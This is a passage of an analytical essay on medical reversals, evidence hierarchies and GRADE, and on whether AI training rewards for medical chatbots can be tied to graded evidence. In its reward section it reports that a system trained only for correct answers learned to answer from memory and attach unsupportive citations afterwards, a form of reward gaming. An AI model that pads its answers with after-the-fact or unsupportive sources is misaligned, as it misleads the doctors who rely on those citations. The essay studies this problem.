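A 2013 overview of the trials described a complex pattern of risks and benefits, and still advised against using hormones to prevent chronic disease. The trials had tested hormones for prevention, mostly in older women, and did not reverse their use for relieving menopausal symptoms. A criterion that penalised every recommendation of hormone therapy would therefore be wrong for many 51-year-olds with severe hot flushes.

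### Peanuts in infancy

Around 2000, health authorities in Britain and the United States advised parents of infants at high risk of allergies not to feed them peanuts until age three. The theory was that early contact might sensitise an immature immune system. Evidence against this theory appeared in 2008, when researchers reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain, who rarely ate peanuts as babies, as among Jewish children in Israel, who often did. The American Academy of Pediatrics dropped its advice that year but did not yet tell parents to introduce peanuts early.

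The LEAP trial (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), published in 2015, enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both. Researchers randomly assigned them to eat peanut products regularly or to avoid them until age five. Among infants with no reaction to peanut on an initial skin test, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic at five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. Eating peanuts therefore prevented about one allergy for every eight or nine infants in this group. Among infants who already had a mild skin reaction, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. The trial excluded infants with stronger reactions, who were probably allergic already.

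Mandrola (2025), in *The 10-year Anniversary of Medical Experts Biggest Flub*, blames the mistake on groupthink, hubris and too much faith in plausible theories. Paediatricians also had little chance to discover it from their own patients. Most high-risk infants who avoided peanuts never became allergic, so the advice usually seemed to work. When a child did become allergic, paediatricians could easily conclude that the child had been at high risk all along. A rubric written in those years would probably have penalised a chatbot for telling parents to give their babies peanut butter.

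### From tested practices to the rest of medicine

These counts cover only practices that researchers chose to test, so they don't show that a quarter of what doctors do is useless. Researchers don't run trials on whether to set a broken leg, for example. Steven Novella, writing for Science-Based Medicine, argues that researchers test an established practice because they already doubt it, and that leading journals may prefer to publish reversals. Both tendencies would make the published reversal rate higher than the rate for medicine as a whole.

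We can write the overall share of practices that fail as

overall share = t × p + (1 − t) × q,

where t is the share of practices that trials have tested, p is the failure rate among those, and q is the failure rate among the rest. The reviews estimate only p. Suppose trials have tested a tenth of all practices and 24% of those fail. If 5% of the untested practices would also fail, the overall share is 7%, but if 30% would, it is 29%.

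We can't assume that q is lower than p. When doctors are sure that a treatment works, they may think it unethical to give anyone a placebo, so their most confident mistakes can go untested. Negative trials may also go unreported, and Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% do.

Another way to count reversals is to compare successive editions of clinical guidelines. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 129 guidelines with at least two editions and found 11 cases in which a medical society advised against something it had previously recommended and offered no replacement. Since a guideline usually contains many recommendations, the reversal rate per recommendation must be far below 11 in 129. But societies usually need new evidence before they reverse a recommendation, and much of their advice has never been strongly tested. *The reversal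 of cardiology practices* reports that only 11% of recommendations in American cardiology guidelines were based on the highest grade of evidence, while 48% were based on the lowest.

Some of the 396 practices may also work after all. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a trial as negative if it missed its main goal or showed no statistically significant advantage on an outcome such as death or quality of life. A treatment with a real benefit can fail that test by chance, especially in a small trial. Researchers often plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of the size they expect. If all 1,644 established practices had worked exactly as well as expected, trials with 80% power would still have missed the benefit of about 329, and the reviewers found only 415 apparent reversals. Chance could explain many of these, but not all, because pooled evidence confirmed 209 and some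 trials found harm.

Two of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues summarise show how weak the evidence for a reversal can be. One trial compared 16 people taking the sleeping pill zopiclone with 12 taking a placebo. In another, researchers assigned 160,921 women aged about 40 to annual mammograms or usual care. After almost 11 years, the screened group had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. The reviewers counted this as a reversal of screening for women in their forties, but in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended mammograms every two years from the age of 40.

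The definition of a reversal also depends on cost. When a trial compared two established treatments, Herrera-Perez and colleagues required the more expensive one to do better, so it could count as a reversal even if it helped patients just as much as the cheaper one. That might matter to an insurer, but a criterion that rewarded the treatment would not have been wrong about its effect on health.

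Trials can also contradict other trials. In *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, Ruchon, Grad and colleagues compared 408 trials from the early 2000s with a medical reference work from 2019, and judged that later evidence had reversed 35 of them (9%). In 17 of the 35, a treatment that had seemed no better than the alternative turned out to be better. For example, a 2003 trial in 184 children found no important benefit from the steroid dexamethasone for sore throats, but a 2009 review of eight trials found that steroids relieved pain about six hours sooner. The 9% may be too low, because Ruchon and colleagues did not separate findings that later research had confirmed from findings that nobody had tested again.

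*Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a review of 158 intensive-care practices. Researchers had retested only 66 of them, and in 56% of those, the new results were inconsistent with the original trial.

Some trials are too unreliable to use. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* summarises a 2025 study that traced 1,330 retracted trials into 4,095 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. The retracted trials changed the direction of the combined effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses.

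### The chance that one criterion is wrong

A developer can't use any of these percentages as the chance that a particular criterion is wrong. They apply most directly to criteria that recommend a treatment doctors already use and researchers have doubted enough to test. Many criteria don't recommend such a treatment. For example, these trials provide little evidence about whether a chatbot should ask what medicines someone takes.

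Even a low error rate adds up across a rubric. If three of its criteria recommend treatments, and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 14% chance that at least one is wrong. If each has a 24% chance, the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 56%.

The developer can get a better estimate than the average reversal rate by looking up the specific treatment. Long use is only weak evidence for a treatment, since some of the cancer practices had lasted for decades before a trial reversed them. A large trial with a clear result is much stronger evidence, provided that the criterion covers the same patients and purpose as the trial.

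## Which kinds of evidence should outrank expert opinion?

Supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s, turned the preference for trials over long experience into a formal evidence hierarchy. For questions about treatment, systematic reviews of randomised trials usually come first, followed by single randomised trials and then observational studies, which compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not. Reports on a few patients rank lower, and expert opinion usually comes last.

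The main reason for this order is confounding. Researchers can adjust for differences between groups that they have measured, such as age, but not for unrecorded ones. Random assignment keeps even unrecorded differences from systematically favouring one group. A surgeon relying on memory usually has no comparison group and may never hear from the patients who went elsewhere.

The ranking applies only to treatments. *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (Worrall, 2002) quotes a 1996 statement by David Sackett and other leaders of the movement, who wanted different studies for other questions. For example, researchers should measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by giving it to patients who might have the disease. Sackett and colleagues also accepted that some treatments need no trial, such as those that save people from an otherwise fatal condition.

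### How GRADE works

Many guideline panels use a more flexible system called GRADE. For each outcome, a panel rates the certainty of the evidence from all the studies together as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and very low certainty means the two probably differ substantially. By default, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low, and the panel then lowers or raises the rating.

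| Reasons to lower certainty | Reasons to raise certainty, mainly for observational studies |
|---|---|
| Flaws in how researchers ran the studies | A large effect, such as a halving or doubling of risk |
| Unexplained disagreement between studies | Larger doses have larger effects |
| Patients, treatments or outcomes unlike those in question | The likely biases would hide the effect, not create it |
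| Too few patients for a precise estimate | |
| Signs that unfavourable results went unpublished | |

Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, used GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence in their own comparison of trials with observational studies. They lowered the rating from high to low, taking off one level because many of the reviews they used had flaws and another because the results varied without explanation.

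GRADE has no starting level for expert opinion. Its developers regard an opinion as an interpretation of evidence, so a panel has to find the evidence behind the expert's opinion and rate that evidence.

The panel rates the strength of its recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) explains that a strong recommendation means that all or almost all fully informed patients would make the same choice. Certainty about the effects does not guarantee that agreement. Suppose excellent trials show that, for every 100 patients treated, a drug prevents one stroke and causes one serious bleed. Some patients would take it and others would refuse, so the panel should make only a weak recommendation.

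Low certainty usually calls for a weak recommendation too, but GRADE's developers accept five exceptions:

- The patient's life is in danger and the treatment might save it. One panel strongly recommended amphotericin for a widespread fungal infection, although it is more toxic than the alternative and only weak evidence suggested that it saves more lives.
- The benefit is uncertain but serious harm is well established.
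- Two treatments seem about equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
- Two options are known to be equally good, and one might be riskier or costlier.
- The benefit is uncertain and the possible harm is catastrophic.

### What randomisation guarantees

Randomisation cannot literally control for every other cause of recovery, known or unknown, although supporters of trials often write that it does. Worrall, a philosopher of science, points out that a random draw can put more frail patients in one group. He argues that even if any given cause will probably be balanced, there may be indefinitely many causes, so the chance that at least one is unbalanced may be high. Fuller (2018) gives an example in *The Confounding Question of Confounding Causes in Randomized Trials*. If each of 14 independent causes has a 95% chance of being balanced, the chance that all of them are is 0.95¹⁴, or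 49%.

Worrall accepts one argument for randomisation, that it stops doctors from steering the patients they expect to do well toward a favoured treatment. But he thinks other ways of preventing doctors from choosing who gets which treatment could work as well. He also thinks that researchers can do no better than rule out the rival explanations that existing knowledge makes plausible, and that a careful study without randomisation can sometimes do this.

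The statistician Stephen Senn replies that a valid trial doesn't need balanced groups. Researchers need to know how far the groups' outcomes could differ by chance, and they can estimate this from how much outcomes vary among patients within each group. Unmeasured causes increase that variation, so they widen the confidence interval. In *Randomization, ratios and rationality* (2012), Senn imagines 300 asthma patients whose lung function depends on 30,000 genes. If we divide the patients at random, the number of genes doesn't change the chance that a 95% confidence interval for a treatment's effect contains the true effect.

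We can write the result of any study that compares two groups as

observed difference = treatment effect + selection bias + chance.

Suppose pain scores among patients who have the same treatment have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 70 patients in each group, the chance term has a standard deviation of 20 × √(2/70), or 3.4 points. With 7,000 in each group, it falls to 0.34. Random assignment removes the selection bias, so a large trial gives an answer close to the treatment effect. In an observational study, surgeons might operate on patients who would have ended up 5 points better anyway. That 5-point bias remains however many patients take part. If the operation does nothing, a study with 7,000 in each group will still show a benefit of about 5 points, give or take 0.7, and the small margin of error will make readers confident in the wrong answer.

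La Caze, Djulbegovic and Senn (2011), in *What does randomisation achieve?*, use the term "confounding by indication" for cases where the doctor's reason for choosing a treatment is related to how the patient will do. Fuller accepts Worrall's point that some causes will usually be unbalanced, but says that perfect balance was the wrong goal. Randomisation is useful because it prevents systematic imbalances. So Worrall is right that randomisation usually leaves some causes unbalanced, but his argument doesn't show that observational studies are as reliable as trials. Whether they are depends on how well researchers can remove selection bias in practice.

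### How often trials and observational studies agree

Toews and colleagues combined 34 reviews that had compared trials with observational studies on the same questions. On average, the risk ratios or odds ratios from trials were 1.08 times those from observational studies (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15). So if a treatment's estimated reduction in the risk of death was 20% in observational studies, it would typically be about 14% in trials.

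The ratio varies a good deal around that average. Toews and colleagues estimate that the ratio in a new review could plausibly fall between 0.81 and 1.44. Trials of the same treatment could then suggest anything from a 35% reduction in risk to a 15% increase. In 10 of 28 reviews, the two kinds of study probably found effects in opposite directions, though their confidence intervals always overlapped.

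Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, compared randomised and non-randomised studies on 346 questions about drugs. They too found no strong evidence that non-randomised studies were too favourable or too unfavourable on average. But for 35.0% of the questions, one kind of study gave an odds ratio at least twice as large as the other. For 37.6%, the two kinds led to different statistical conclusions, usually because one found a clear effect and the other was inconclusive. The two kinds of study found clear effects in opposite directions for only four drugs.

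Many of these disagreements could be due to chance, since a typical question had only three trials and two other studies, most of them small. But the two kinds of study differed by a statistically significant amount on 15.6% of all the questions, compared with the roughly 5% expected from chance alone. Some of these differences may reflect the patients or doses studied rather than bias. Even so, errors that cancel out over hundreds of drugs can still mislead a patient who is considering one of them.

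Worrall raises a problem for all such comparisons. If trials and observational studies disagree, we can conclude that the observational studies were wrong only if we already have reason to trust the trials more. That reason comes from the argument about selection bias, not from the comparisons.

Neither review tested expert opinion. The oncologists who could not tell which cancer trials would succeed are more direct evidence on that.

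### Parachutes

We don't need a randomised trial to be sure that parachutes work. Gordon Smith and Jill Pell made this point in a 2003 spoof review in the *BMJ*, for which they searched for such trials and found none. Worrall makes the same point about penicillin for pneumonia and surgery for acute appendicitis, which doctors accepted without randomised trials.

The philosopher Jeremy Howick defends a qualified hierarchy of evidence. In his view, a study is good evidence for a treatment when the effect is larger than all the plausible biases together could produce. Trials usually provide better evidence than observational studies because they leave fewer rival explanations, even if they don't balance every cause. But when an effect is dramatic, an observational study is enough. Worrall cites a rule of thumb from the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto, who thought selection bias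 could easily create a twofold difference in outcomes but not a tenfold one.

Worrall's main example falls between these two figures. In the late 1970s, doctors in Michigan began using ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to treat newborns with persistent pulmonary hypertension, a severe failure of circulation through the lungs. More than 80% of such babies had died with conventional treatment, but fewer than 20% died with ECMO. The doctors expected their colleagues to dismiss this comparison with earlier patients, so they reluctantly ran a randomised trial.

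The researchers chose each baby's treatment by drawing a ball from an urn that started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. When a baby survived, they added a ball for the treatment that baby had received, and when a baby died, they added one for the other treatment. The first baby had ECMO and lived, and the second had conventional treatment and died. Every later draw selected ECMO. All 11 babies who had ECMO survived, including two treated after the trial had officially finished. If ECMO had done nothing and each baby had faced an 80% risk of death, the chance of all 11 surviving would have been 0.2¹¹, about one in 49 million.

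Chance was therefore an unlikely explanation, but the babies or their general care could have differed from those of earlier years. Some critics rejected the result because only one baby had received conventional treatment. In a British trial of 185 newborns with severe breathing failure, reported in 1996, 32% of the ECMO group died, compared with 59% of the conventional group. The British babies had a wider range of conditions, so the figures are not directly comparable with Michigan's. The Michigan doctors were still right that ECMO saves lives, though their comparison may have exaggerated how many.

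Few disputed treatments are like parachutes, which save almost everyone who would otherwise die at once. A pill that lowers the ten-year risk of a heart attack from 10% to 8% has an effect far smaller than ordinary selection bias can produce. The heart drugs tested in the CAST trial more than doubled deaths, yet they did not look dangerous to the doctors who prescribed them. A doctor who compares a treatment to a parachute needs to show that its effect is comparably large and obvious.

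### Other patients

In *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2007) accepts that a well-run trial can prove something, but thinks that people misread what it proves. She reasons that if the groups in an ideal trial have the same mix of all other causes, and recovery is more common with the treatment, then the treatment must have caused recovery in at least some people in the trial. Extending the result to a new population requires assuming that the population includes the kind of people the treatment helped and that the treatment acts the same way there. The trial itself provides no evidence for either assumption.

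Suppose a treatment lowers pain by 10 points in one type of patient and raises it by 10 in another. In a trial where 70% of patients are of the first type, it lowers pain by 4 points on average. In a clinic where only 30% are, it raises pain by 4 points on average.

Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, distinguishes "it works somewhere" from "it will work for us". To get from the first to the second, doctors need to understand why a treatment works, what else has to be present and what could prevent it from working. The Heimlich manoeuvre for choking relies on anatomy that almost everyone shares, so doctors can expect it to work in people unlike those already studied, unless swelling is holding the object in place.

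Defenders of trials mostly concede this. Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, responded to a paper by Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton, and liked its discussion of generalising far more than its criticism of randomisation. Panels using GRADE already lower the certainty of evidence when the patients in a trial differ from those the guideline is for. The problem also affects observational studies and clinical experience, since a surgeon's past patients are a particular group too. So Cartwright's argument is a reason to have experts judge whether a result applies to a patient, but not a reason to treat their opinion as better evidence that the treatment works.

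### Mechanisms

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish that a treatment works, researchers normally need both evidence that people who receive it do better and evidence of a mechanism by which it could help them. An association alone could come from chance or confounding, and evidence of a mechanism alone doesn't rule out that the treatment also does something else that cancels the benefit.

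A 2001 trial by Leonard Leibovici shows why mechanisms matter. He randomly split 3,393 people who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections into two groups, then had someone pray for one group four to ten years after their stay. The prayer group turned out to have had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Hardly anyone concluded that prayer can change the past, because nobody knows of a mechanism that would allow it.

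Critics reply that doctors often know a treatment works long before they know how. People took aspirin for pain for decades before researchers worked out its mechanism in the 1970s. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors, as with the heart drugs in CAST and the advice to keep peanuts from babies. But Russo and Williamson don't claim that a mechanism is enough, and the CAST drugs fail their test because doctors had no good evidence about the drugs' effect on deaths before the trial. Their defenders add that researchers need only show that some mechanism exists, without knowing its details, and that large, well-run trials can help show this.

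That defence narrows the disagreement. If good trials can provide both kinds of evidence, they can still outrank a doctor's theory about how a treatment works. Separate evidence about mechanisms matters most when a trial is small, its result is surprising, or the patient differs from the participants.

### The case against any ranking

Stegenga (2014), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, argues that medicine should stop using evidence hierarchies, even the most sophisticated ones, because they have methodological, philosophical and formal problems. One common complaint is that ranking evidence by study type can put a badly run trial above an excellent observational study. Another is that such a ranking gives no guidance on how to combine conflicting kinds of evidence.

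GRADE partly answers the first complaint. A panel can lower a poor trial's rating to very low and raise the rating of a strong observational study. Newer guidance lets observational studies start at high if the panel assesses their biases in detail, though most then lose levels for confounding. Study type then matters mainly for showing which biases to look for, and little of the original ranking is left. Even without a ranking, a panel would still have to ask how an expert could know that a treatment works. An expert who can cite only remembered successes has not ruled out selection bias or natural recovery.

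### Expert opinion in guidelines

Experts can also provide evidence. A surgeon who writes that an operation helps most patients is giving an opinion. If the same surgeon lists every patient from the past year, with pain scores before and after the operation, that is expert evidence, which other people can check. A guideline panel can collect such evidence by asking each member how many relevant patients they have treated and how those patients fared, preferably from records. Evidence without a comparison group will usually be rated very low certainty, but the Michigan doctors' survival records for ECMO show that it can be informative.

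Some medical guidelines group expert opinion with limited data. European and American cardiology societies label the evidence for each recommendation A, B or C. Level A generally requires several randomised trials, and level B covers a single randomised trial or studies without randomisation. According to *Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy management*, the European level C covers small studies, patient registries and expert consensus, whereas recent American guidelines label limited data and expert opinion separately.

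Few recommendations are at level A. Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues examined 2,930 recommendations in American cardiology guidelines in 2019, and Physician's Weekly reports that 8.5% were at level A, 50.0% at level B and 41.5% at level C. A 2009 review had found 11% at level A, according to NEJM Journal Watch, so the share had not risen in ten years.

Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, updated the count with 76 European and American guidelines from 2013 to 2024. They found 14.1% of recommendations at level A and 46.0% at level C, with no clear trend over time. They describe level C as expert opinion alone, but it also includes small studies, so 46.0% is an upper limit on the share based only on opinion. The guidelines gave 5,338 recommendations the strongest rating in favour, but only 1,535 recommendations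 of any kind were at level A, so at least 71% of the strongest recommendations lacked level A evidence.

This is not always a fault, because a single good trial counts as level B and some recommendations concern matters that nobody would test in a trial. Yao and colleagues looked more closely at strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence. They compared recommendations labelled consensus-based with those labelled evidence-based in guidelines from two American organisations, ACC/AHA (cardiology) and ASCO (cancer). The table covers only recommendations with low-quality evidence. Yao and colleagues judged a strong recommendation unjustified if it met none of GRADE's five exceptions.

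| Organisation and method | Recommendations | Strong | Strong and unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA, consensus-based | 200 | 58% | 56% |
| ACC/AHA, evidence-based | 304 | 38% | 31% |
| ASCO, consensus-based | 292 | 32% | 25% |
| ASCO, evidence-based | 112 | 27% | 9% |

Panels that relied on consensus were more likely to make strong recommendations from weak evidence. They also mostly favoured intervention, as did 113 of the 115 strong consensus-based recommendations in cardiology.

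The figures for unjustified recommendations probably include some sensible advice. One of Yao and colleagues' examples is that doctors should calculate a patient's individual risk before a heart valve procedure and discuss it with the patient. Few people would want a trial to test that advice. Yao and colleagues did not separate such statements of good practice from other recommendations, and panels may use consensus more often for them, which would explain part of the gap. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (2023) found that most strong recommendations based on such evidence in a set of national guidelines fit one of the five exceptions, although none of the guidelines mentioned the exceptions.

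Yao and colleagues also object to the labels. Every guideline involves consensus, because every panel has to interpret studies and reach agreement. The label does harm when a panel treats it as permission to be more confident than the evidence allows.

### Applying evidence to a patient

Even strict supporters of trials need experts to run and interpret them. Cartwright points out that people who know only about methods may miss problems in a particular trial, such as a difference in care between the groups that a specialist would recognise as important. Experts also know which outcomes matter in a disease and how long they take to appear.

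A doctor treating a patient has to diagnose the problem, decide whether the patient resembles the people in the trials, and look for anything that could make the treatment ineffective or dangerous. Doctors can often check these judgments soon afterwards, so their experience is a better guide to them than to small or delayed treatment effects. The patient has to weigh the possible benefit against the risks.

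A surgeon can examine the woman with the worn meniscus to see whether her knee truly locks. If it does, the Finnish trial did not cover cases like hers, and she may have a good reason to consider surgery. If it doesn't, the surgeon's memory of patients who felt better after the operation is weaker evidence than the trial.

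## Can a reward be tied to graded evidence?

In HealthBench, physicians chose the points for each criterion, and the score does not show whether a criterion rests on a large trial or on habit. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that this reliance on expert opinion risks building regional biases and personal quirks into the test. They want developers to base rewards on clinical guidelines that draw on systematic reviews and GRADE ratings, and to record which edition of a guideline each reward uses.

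*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes this plan as a proposal only, because its Kenyan authors worked from published documents, had no access to models or computing power, and ran no evaluation.

### Linking criteria to guidelines

Under the plan, every rubric criterion would cite a guideline. A criterion about the woman's worn meniscus could cite a recommendation on tears caused by wear. If the guideline panel later changed its advice, the developer could find every criterion that depended on it without searching every rubric. *GAPS* (2025) also objects that HealthBench has no formal link to the evidence hierarchy. *GAPS* generates criteria automatically from guidelines with a method based on GRADE, but uses them to test models, not to train them.

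Links alone might change the criteria less than critics of HealthBench expect. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) found that passages in guidelines or similar documents directly support about 86% of HealthBench Professional's criteria on clinical facts or decisions. Large studies estimate that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time, so they seem to rely on guidelines more when they write criteria than when they treat patients. Many guideline recommendations also rest on small studies or expert opinion, so a criterion linked to one of them would still be close to an expert's view.

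### Weighting criteria by certainty

The plan therefore also gives criteria more weight when the evidence behind them is stronger. Suppose a developer awards 4 points for a criterion with high-certainty evidence, 3 for moderate, 2 for low and 1 for very low. A short rubric for the woman with the painful knee might look like this:

| Criterion | Certainty | Equal weights | Evidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|
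| Tells her that the operation did no better than a sham operation | High | 1 | 4 |
| Asks whether her knee truly locks | Very low | 1 | 1 |
| Tells her to get urgent care if the knee becomes hot and swollen and she has a fever | Very low | 1 | 1 |

An answer that only reports the trial scores 1/3 (0.33) with equal weights and 4/6 (0.67) with evidence weights. An answer that asks about locking and warns about fever, which could mean an infected joint, but leaves out the trial scores 0.67 with equal weights and 0.33 with evidence weights. Changing the weights therefore reverses which answer the training favours.

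When experts are wrong, the weighting works as Mutisya and colleagues intend. If surgeons had relied only on their experience to write a criterion that rewarded recommending the operation, it would have carried 1 point instead of 4. So would a criterion that rewarded the old advice to keep peanuts from babies.

But the weighting also gives few points to sound advice that nobody has tested. No researcher would randomly assign people with infected joints to stay at home, so the warning about fever will never earn many points. Asking about locking also earns few points, although the answer determines whether the trial applies to this woman. A system trained on such scores would learn to state well-studied facts and skip the questions needed to apply them.

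A developer could limit the damage by applying evidence weights only to claims about what a treatment does and letting physicians set the points for questions, warnings and tone. Weighting by the strength of a recommendation would also protect the fever warning, since GRADE makes an exception for threats to life, but it would let some of the panels' overconfidence back into the reward. The developer could instead use the certainty rating to judge how confident the answer sounds. An answer would lose points for presenting weak evidence as settled, but an important warning would keep its full weight.

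### Local overrides and later results

Mutisya and colleagues point out that HealthBench covers neglected tropical diseases sparsely and that its criteria can clash with regional guidelines. Their plan includes rules that override a criterion where local conditions require it. For example, where the nearest scanner is a day's journey away, an override could replace a criterion that rewards sending a patient for an MRI with one that rewards a physical examination and a follow-up visit. Someone has to write these rules and decide when they apply, so this part of the plan again depends on expert judgment.

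The plan would also use delayed outcomes to adjust the reward. If patients who followed some advice did worse than expected, the developer could lower the score for that advice before the next edition of the guideline appeared. To do this, the developer would have to separate the effect of the advice from everything else that happened to those patients, and linking the reward to a guideline does not help with that.

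### Systems trained on related rewards

Several groups have trained models on rewards that involve guidelines or published evidence, though none of the four described here weighted the reward by GRADE certainty. The nearest to a guideline reward concerns medical imaging. Panels at the American College of Radiology review studies, rate them with GRADE and label each scan as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate for a given kind of patient. Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, took about 1,800 of these labels, covering 30 conditions, and used 70% of them to train a small Llama model. One version of their reward was

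reward = (1 if the label matches the panel's, otherwise 0) × (similarity between the panel's reasons and the model's).

They computed the similarity by matching each of the panel's reasons with the closest sentence in the model's reasoning and averaging the results. A separate reward covered formatting.

The measure of success was an F1 score averaged over the three labels, so a model couldn't score well by always choosing the most common one. A model rewarded only for the right label and format scored 33.5%. Adding summaries of the studies the panel had cited raised this to 45.6%, and adding the reward for matching the panel's reasons raised it to 51.6%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from the summaries and one-third from the added reward. On four new conditions, the final model scored 44.5%, below the 51.7% of a much larger Llama model with no special training.

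The target was still the panel's opinion, though a well-informed one. Tziakouri and Menolascina also left out cases where the panel had not reached consensus, so the model was not trained on contested questions. They used GRADE ratings to help choose which studies to give the model when no guideline covers a condition.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, rewarded the way a model uses evidence. Their criteria follow five steps from evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. Clinicians helped to design 26 criteria, which an automatic procedure cut to 15 by merging those that overlapped and removing those that answers almost always or almost never met. A language model then judged each step of the reasoning against the criteria that applied to it. The training signal for a step was

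signal = (how the final answer compares with others) + 0.05 × (how the step compares with similar steps).

Across seven sets of medical exam questions, this raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy to 47.8%, from 41.0% when the reward covered only the final answer. A larger version improved from 56.5% to 61.2%. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied the criteria to whole attempts instead of single steps, the small model reached only 41.5%, perhaps because an early search then got credit or blame for what the model did later. Scores for appraising evidence also rose, from 26.1 to 48.5 out of 100 for the larger model. But appraisal here meant judging whether a passage was relevant and supported the point, which is much easier than rating certainty as a guideline panel would.

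Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models to diagnose heart conditions from intensive-care records. Their reward was

reward = format + correctness + 2 × support.

A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched one coded in the hospital's records. To measure support, a separate language model estimated how strongly the patient's notes and any retrieved documents backed or contradicted the reasoning. For one small Llama model, the accuracy score for its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. A version trained without the support term scored 57.5 on accuracy, so rewarding support lowered the score by about three points. Gains were much smaller for some other models. On American bar exam questions, a larger Llama model's accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, but the share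 of its correct answers with good support roughly doubled, to 67.6%.

The clearest evidence that such a term matters comes from *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026). The system it describes searches guidelines, drug information and research abstracts before answering an exam question, and lists claims with citations. The paper calls a reward for the right answer "outcome-only", but the outcome is an exam mark, not what happened to a patient. This reward made the system more accurate but its citations much worse, because the system had learned to answer from memory and attach sources afterwards.

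| Training | Exam accuracy | Claims with no citation or an unsupportive one |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good examples | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Adding a reward for right answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Adding a separate bonus for support | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Full reward: credit for right answers only if every claim has support | 75.1% | 4.7% |

With the bonus alone, the system could still earn the reward for a right answer while inventing its reasons. Making that reward depend on the reasons prevented this. Chen and colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the system trained with the full reward and by 5 for the one rewarded only for right answers, which suggests that the first system was using what it read.

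### Supported claims and true claims

A claim can be properly cited and still be false. Before the Finnish trial, a chatbot could have recommended the knee operation and cited a report of patients who felt better afterwards. A reward for citing supporting evidence would have given that answer a high score, provided that it described the report accurately, and would have penalised a chatbot that correctly doubted the operation but found no source.

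Tamo and colleagues call a wrong answer with strong support a "grounded error". They acknowledge that their reward does not check whether the evidence is correct, so outdated sources can lead to well-cited mistakes. They also acknowledge that good citations may make a wrong conclusion look authoritative. Chen and colleagues also require the answer to be right, but the exam's answer key decides what is right. If experts wrote an outdated treatment into the key, the system would be rewarded for finding a source that supported it.

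Rewarding support is still worthwhile because support lets a doctor check the claim. Chen and colleagues describe a system that recommends the right heart drug but gives a 38% reduction in events when the trial found 14%. A doctor who followed the citation would find the mistake. If the citation were fabricated, the doctor would have to redo the search.

Tests of these systems have the same limitation as the rewards. For instance, *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) reports that its guideline-based system scored 50.4 on HealthBench's Hard conversations, compared with 45.7 for a system that only retrieved five passages. HealthBench scores answers against physicians' criteria, so the gain doesn't show whether the advice was more often true.

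### Can models judge the evidence themselves?

If guidelines are slow or incomplete, a developer might ask a model to read the studies and grade them. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested part of this skill in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They wrote 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful systematic reviews, and gave 25 models the studies behind each conclusion. The five possible answers were that an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, that the effect was uncertain, or that the data were insufficient.

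The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions. The best human expert, working under time pressure, scored higher but still below 75%. Models did worst when the right answer was that the effect was uncertain, because they tended to pick a definite answer instead. Instructing them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not fix this.

DeepSeek V3 was also less accurate when individual studies did not point to the review's conclusion. It was right 92% of the time when every study did and 41% of the time when none did. In one example, three trials compared two ways for untrained bystanders to give CPR, and none found a significant difference in survival. Pooled, they showed 21% better survival with uninterrupted chest compressions. A model read the three separate results and answered that there was no difference. Combining studies is most useful in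 these cases. If the reward came from a model that counts significant results one study at a time, it would repeat the mistake across thousands of answers.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenEvidence, a medical search company, has already released a tool for doctors that grades the evidence behind its answers and marks a claim U when it cannot assign a grade. A reward model could likewise send claims it cannot grade to a human panel, which is safer than forcing a rating onto them.

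### When guidelines are old, silent or unsuitable

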